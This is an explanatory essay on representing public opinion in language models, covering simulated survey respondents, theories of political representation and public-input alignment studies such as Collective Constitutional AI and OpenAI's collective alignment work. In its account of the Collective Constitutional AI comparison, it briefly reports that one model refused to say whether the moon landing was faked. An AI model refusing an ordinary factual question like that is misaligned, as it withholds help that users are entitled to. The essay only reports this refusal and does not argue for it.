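The people in the sample have to represent the population. Only 2.3% of Park's participants had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6%. If 30% of people without a degree and 60% of everyone else supported a policy, overall support would be 56.8%, but perfect predictions for a sample like Park's would add up to 59.3%. Weighting can correct this, though about 24 participants would then represent a tenth of the country. Simulating more people reduces sampling noise but leaves any bias in the predictions. Wang and colleagues found that simulated answers stopped getting closer to the human distribution after 50 to 100 simulated people, while the error from sampling real answers kept shrinking towards zero.

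The software then has to average the probabilities or sample from them, and the probabilities have to be right on average for each question. The models that read value profiles are well calibrated overall, so answers they give a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time. Overall calibration isn't quite enough, because a model can still be ten points too high on one question and ten too low on another. Human answers to a question can correct such errors in its total, even when predictions for individuals remain poor.

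Özkan proposes first asking the model how answers are distributed across the whole population, then giving each simulated person an answer that fits both the overall shares and that person's profile. In the election test, the model's stated distribution was 0.051 from the official result in total variation distance, compared with 0.454 for the agents' votes. The model had probably memorised the result, and on survey questions its stated distributions were too spread out. Setting the overall shares before assigning individual answers still seems sensible, and those shares could come from a real survey, as in Imam's method.

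Finally, each simulated person's answers have to stay linked across questions. If the same 60% of people support two policies, and the model gives everyone a 0.6 probability of supporting each, independent draws leave only 36% who support both. The remedy, as in the design that Williams and colleagues describe, is to draw the second answer with the first in view:

P(y₁, y₂ | person) = P(y₁ | person) × P(y₂ | person, y₁)

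Models can also link answers too tightly. The average strength of the correlation between pairs of General Social Survey questions was 0.12 among Park's participants, 0.36 among agents given demographic traits and 0.21 among those given interviews and survey answers. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and found that demographic personas distort how those attitudes relate to one another. A population of such personas contains too few people who combine, say, conservative views on crime with liberal views on welfare, even if the right number hold each view.

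## Whether a population's opinions are the right thing to represent

A model could match every group's response distribution, and link its answers to different questions as people do, and still be a poor representative, because resembling people isn't the same as serving them. Political theorists have argued about this difference in elected representatives since at least the eighteenth century.

### Resembling people and acting for them

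The most influential modern account of representation is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin distinguishes several views. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people represented. In substantive representation, the representative acts on their behalf and in their interest. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their position and how people can punish them, and symbolic representation concerns whether people accept them.

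Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as the population does, is a descriptive standard. But a model that helps someone appeal a tax bill is supposed to act for that person, so it hardly matters whether the model resembles the public. A commercial model is barely a representative by the formalistic standard, because users didn't choose its rules and can do little about them except switch to a competitor.

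A related dispute is about how representatives should decide. A delegate follows constituents' expressed preferences, while a trustee uses their own judgment of what is best. Pitkin wanted to keep both demands. In her view, representatives may go against people's wishes, but they owe an explanation, and people should judge them by it. However, she never adequately specified how to identify the interests a trustee is meant to serve. A developer who overrides public opinion for users' own good also needs a way to identify those users' interests.

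*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) criticises Pitkin's contrast between "standing for" and "acting for" because it omits another relation, representing someone *as* something. Persona prompting represents people in this way, since a model that answers as a Republican portrays Republicans as holding certain views, whether or not they would accept that description.

### Proportion, range or agreed norms

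The case for mirroring opinion in proportion starts from equality, since everyone counts once and no developer decides whose views matter. Outsiders can also check the result against a survey. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* does this by measuring how close a model's default answers are to the whole population's. A lopsided default may also do harm by influencing users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own views on policy. But even Sorensen and colleagues recommend proportional matching mainly for tasks such as simulating surveys.

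Supporters of Overton pluralism want one response to set out the range of reasonable views. Popularity is a poor guide to which arguments deserve consideration, and someone making up their mind needs the reasons on each side more than a conclusion. Sorensen's doctoral thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), counts the narrowing of models' answers in post-training as a loss of pluralism.

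Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no common scale for comparing those values. Adding up preferences therefore may not track what is good for people. It also may not track what is acceptable, since a wish to humiliate a neighbour counts like any other. They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those norms. Different systems could follow different norms, so a debate trainer could argue one side while a medical assistant could not.

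People may not agree, and somebody would then have to decide who has a stake and what those people would accept if they were reasonable. That would give the person deciding much of the power that the agreement was meant to share.

### A false belief, a moral dispute and a small minority

Suppose 60% of a population wrongly believes that a vaccine causes a certain disease. A model designed to match the population's opinions should repeat that claim in six replies out of ten, which is correct in a simulated survey but dangerous in medical advice. Defenders of this approach can exempt questions that evidence settles, but then they are putting accuracy ahead of matching opinion. Overton pluralism has a similar problem. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population would agree with it, so a popular falsehood could qualify unless the definition also excludes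 claims that the evidence refutes. Agreed norms work best here, because people who hold the false belief think the evidence supports it and can therefore still accept the rule that an assistant should follow the evidence.

A model that mirrors a population's opinions answers a moral question, such as Gallup's on abortion, with a verdict picked at random, so someone who asks twice may get opposite answers. Setting out the positions seems clearly better for a person who wants to think the question through. A model following a norm of neutrality would give much the same reply, though a church's own assistant could reasonably follow another norm.

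However, people also disagree about norms. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had people rate criteria for a good reply to a question about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Two criteria with positive average ratings conflicted, so the ratings alone didn't settle how to reply. One was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other was to include Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice.

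The third case is about an interest more than an opinion. Suppose 2% of users rely on screen readers and need plain text, while everyone else prefers elaborate layouts. A model that matches these preferences in proportion, without knowing who is asking, writes plain text in 2% of its replies. The minority's preference is then represented in exact proportion, but these users get a readable reply only one time in fifty. A norm that replies must be accessible would help them with little inconvenience to the majority, but only if the people who write the norms know about the need. Listing the range of views on page layout wouldn't help.

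### What survey answers leave out

Representing people's values requires finding out what they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to framing effects and anchoring, where how a choice is presented changes what people choose. If someone answers two wordings of a question differently, it isn't obvious which answer expresses their values. This objection has less force where the effect is small, as it often is with the order of answer options.

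People's general statements about what they value also predict their particular choices poorly. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate how important various qualities were in a language model, then had them talk to models and explain, again with ratings, which replies they chose. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible, so the result doesn't prove that people misreport what they value.

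People's choices also don't show the reasons behind them. Two people may rank the same reply first, one because it is neutral and the other because it is short, and then disagree about the next reply. To learn people's reasons, Hitzig and colleagues collected about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. This is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, although people can be as vague or inconsistent about their reasons as about anything else.

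Finally, opinions change, as Americans' views on immigration did between 2024 and 2026. Tomašev and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what happens when assistants hold on to their users' past values. Each person has values V, and that person's assistant has an estimate M of them. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The person's values move a fraction α towards M, because the assistant influences its user, and a fraction w towards the values that best suit current conditions. If those conditions drift at a steady speed v, and social influence and random changes are left out, these rules imply that people's values settle at a constant distance behind:

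lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without influence from the assistant, the lag is v/w. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, it is three times as long. If the assistant never updates its estimate, the lag keeps growing. The model contains no data from people, and it assumes that some set of values suits the times best, which people in many moral traditions would dispute. Still, it gives a reason to worry about training on old surveys. New surveys reduce the risk but don't remove it, because they measure opinions that AI models have already influenced.

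Surveys are still useful despite these objections. Anyone who claims to know people's real values more accurately than their survey answers reflect them needs other evidence, and Pitkin's trouble with objective interests suggests that such evidence is hard to find.

### Whose feedback changes the result

The participants in Kirk and colleagues' study were born in 75 countries, and the sample included groups meant to match the British and American populations. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023 and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The researchers tested how the choice of participants changes which existing model ranks highest. They didn't train a model on the feedback.

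The ranking of models changes a good deal depending on who is asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, the small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is noise, since random panels of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then let panels of 10 to 100 people pick one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the American population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A panel can therefore score well on average welfare because it leaves out a minority. No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model won at most 45% of the time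 when an American saw it beside three others picked at random, where chance would give 25%.

The participants also disagreed about how much a model should share their values, though they largely agreed that it should be factual. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of qualities such as factuality at 86 to 89 on average, with little spread. They rated value alignment at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. The sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English and did paid online tasks.

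In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more than white participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the rating scale.

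Seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters were each trained separately on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings made replies 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's did. Replies scored about five points higher on emotional awareness when models were trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from white rather than Black participants.

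This doesn't show that some groups give better feedback than others. GPT-4o mini scored the replies, so one model's ratings of emotional awareness were the standard in a study of how much people disagree about it. People within the same group also disagreed. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That fits Wu and Bodhwani's advice to use demographic labels to decide whom to ask, and not to assume that a group has one viewpoint.

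Ali and colleagues also varied how they handled disagreement. The table shows how much training on each version of the data reduced the toxicity score:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it erases the disagreement about each reply. The gain may come mostly from keeping information about how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards. Five-point ratings also worked 22% better than yes-or-no ratings. Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, so requiring full agreement left little training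 data. These results don't show whether the trained models preserved minorities' views, because the test measured only toxicity. Conservatives, older people and gender minorities were under-represented among the raters.

### Asking the public for rules

Instead of rating replies, people can help to write the rules. Constitutional AI is a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, had 1,002 American adults propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the team had 275 statements. It sorted the voters into two opinion groups and ranked the statements by group-aware consensus:

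GAC = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose group 1 contains two thirds of the voters. A statement with 95% support in group 1 and 50% in group 2 has 80% support overall and a GAC of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. A statement with 75% support in both groups is less popular overall but ranks higher, because its GAC is 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% support in each group.

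*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The formula stops one opinion group from overruling the other, but it doesn't protect a minority within a group. If 5% of a group's members reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement's GAC falls only from 1 to 0.95. The high cutoff also keeps statements that divide Americans out of the constitution.

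Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, with everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models were equally good at general knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

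On OpinionQA, the public's model also gave answers that were 2–3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If they are right, the principles people chose for the model made its answers less like their own opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model represents people best by matching their opinions.

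Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had tested how well such models follow specific principles. Huang and colleagues also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI and couldn't balance the sample by race. Participants did not decide what should happen when two of their principles conflict.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's existing Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to prompts on subjective matters. A model that applied the Model Spec to the same replies agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The disagreement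 over pseudoscience and conspiracy theories suggests that even the norm of following the evidence is less widely accepted than it might seem.

The company turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences but didn't adopt proposals on tailored political content or erotica. It explained that participants had judged single replies without considering wider risks, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI was acting as a trustee, and it gave reasons, as Pitkin says a trustee should. But the participants had no vote on the final wording, and OpenAI has interests of its own. One of the three goals in its *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. The study also left out anyone who couldn't read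 English, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States.

*CoVal*, published in January 2026, uses the criteria that the same participants rated and wrote. It is a tool for measuring models, and OpenAI doesn't report training one on it. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). A reply earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

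This formula hides some of the disagreement that the project was meant to record. If half of the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, the average is 0, the same as if every rater were indifferent. The formula can also give one person's rating a lot of weight. Criteria written by participants were rated only by the person who wrote them, so a single rating of 10 scores 10 points, as much as an average of 5 from 16 people. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often favours the dominant views.

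Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new replies with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. When two replies had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. The researchers suggest reporting separate results for subgroups when people's preferences are split.
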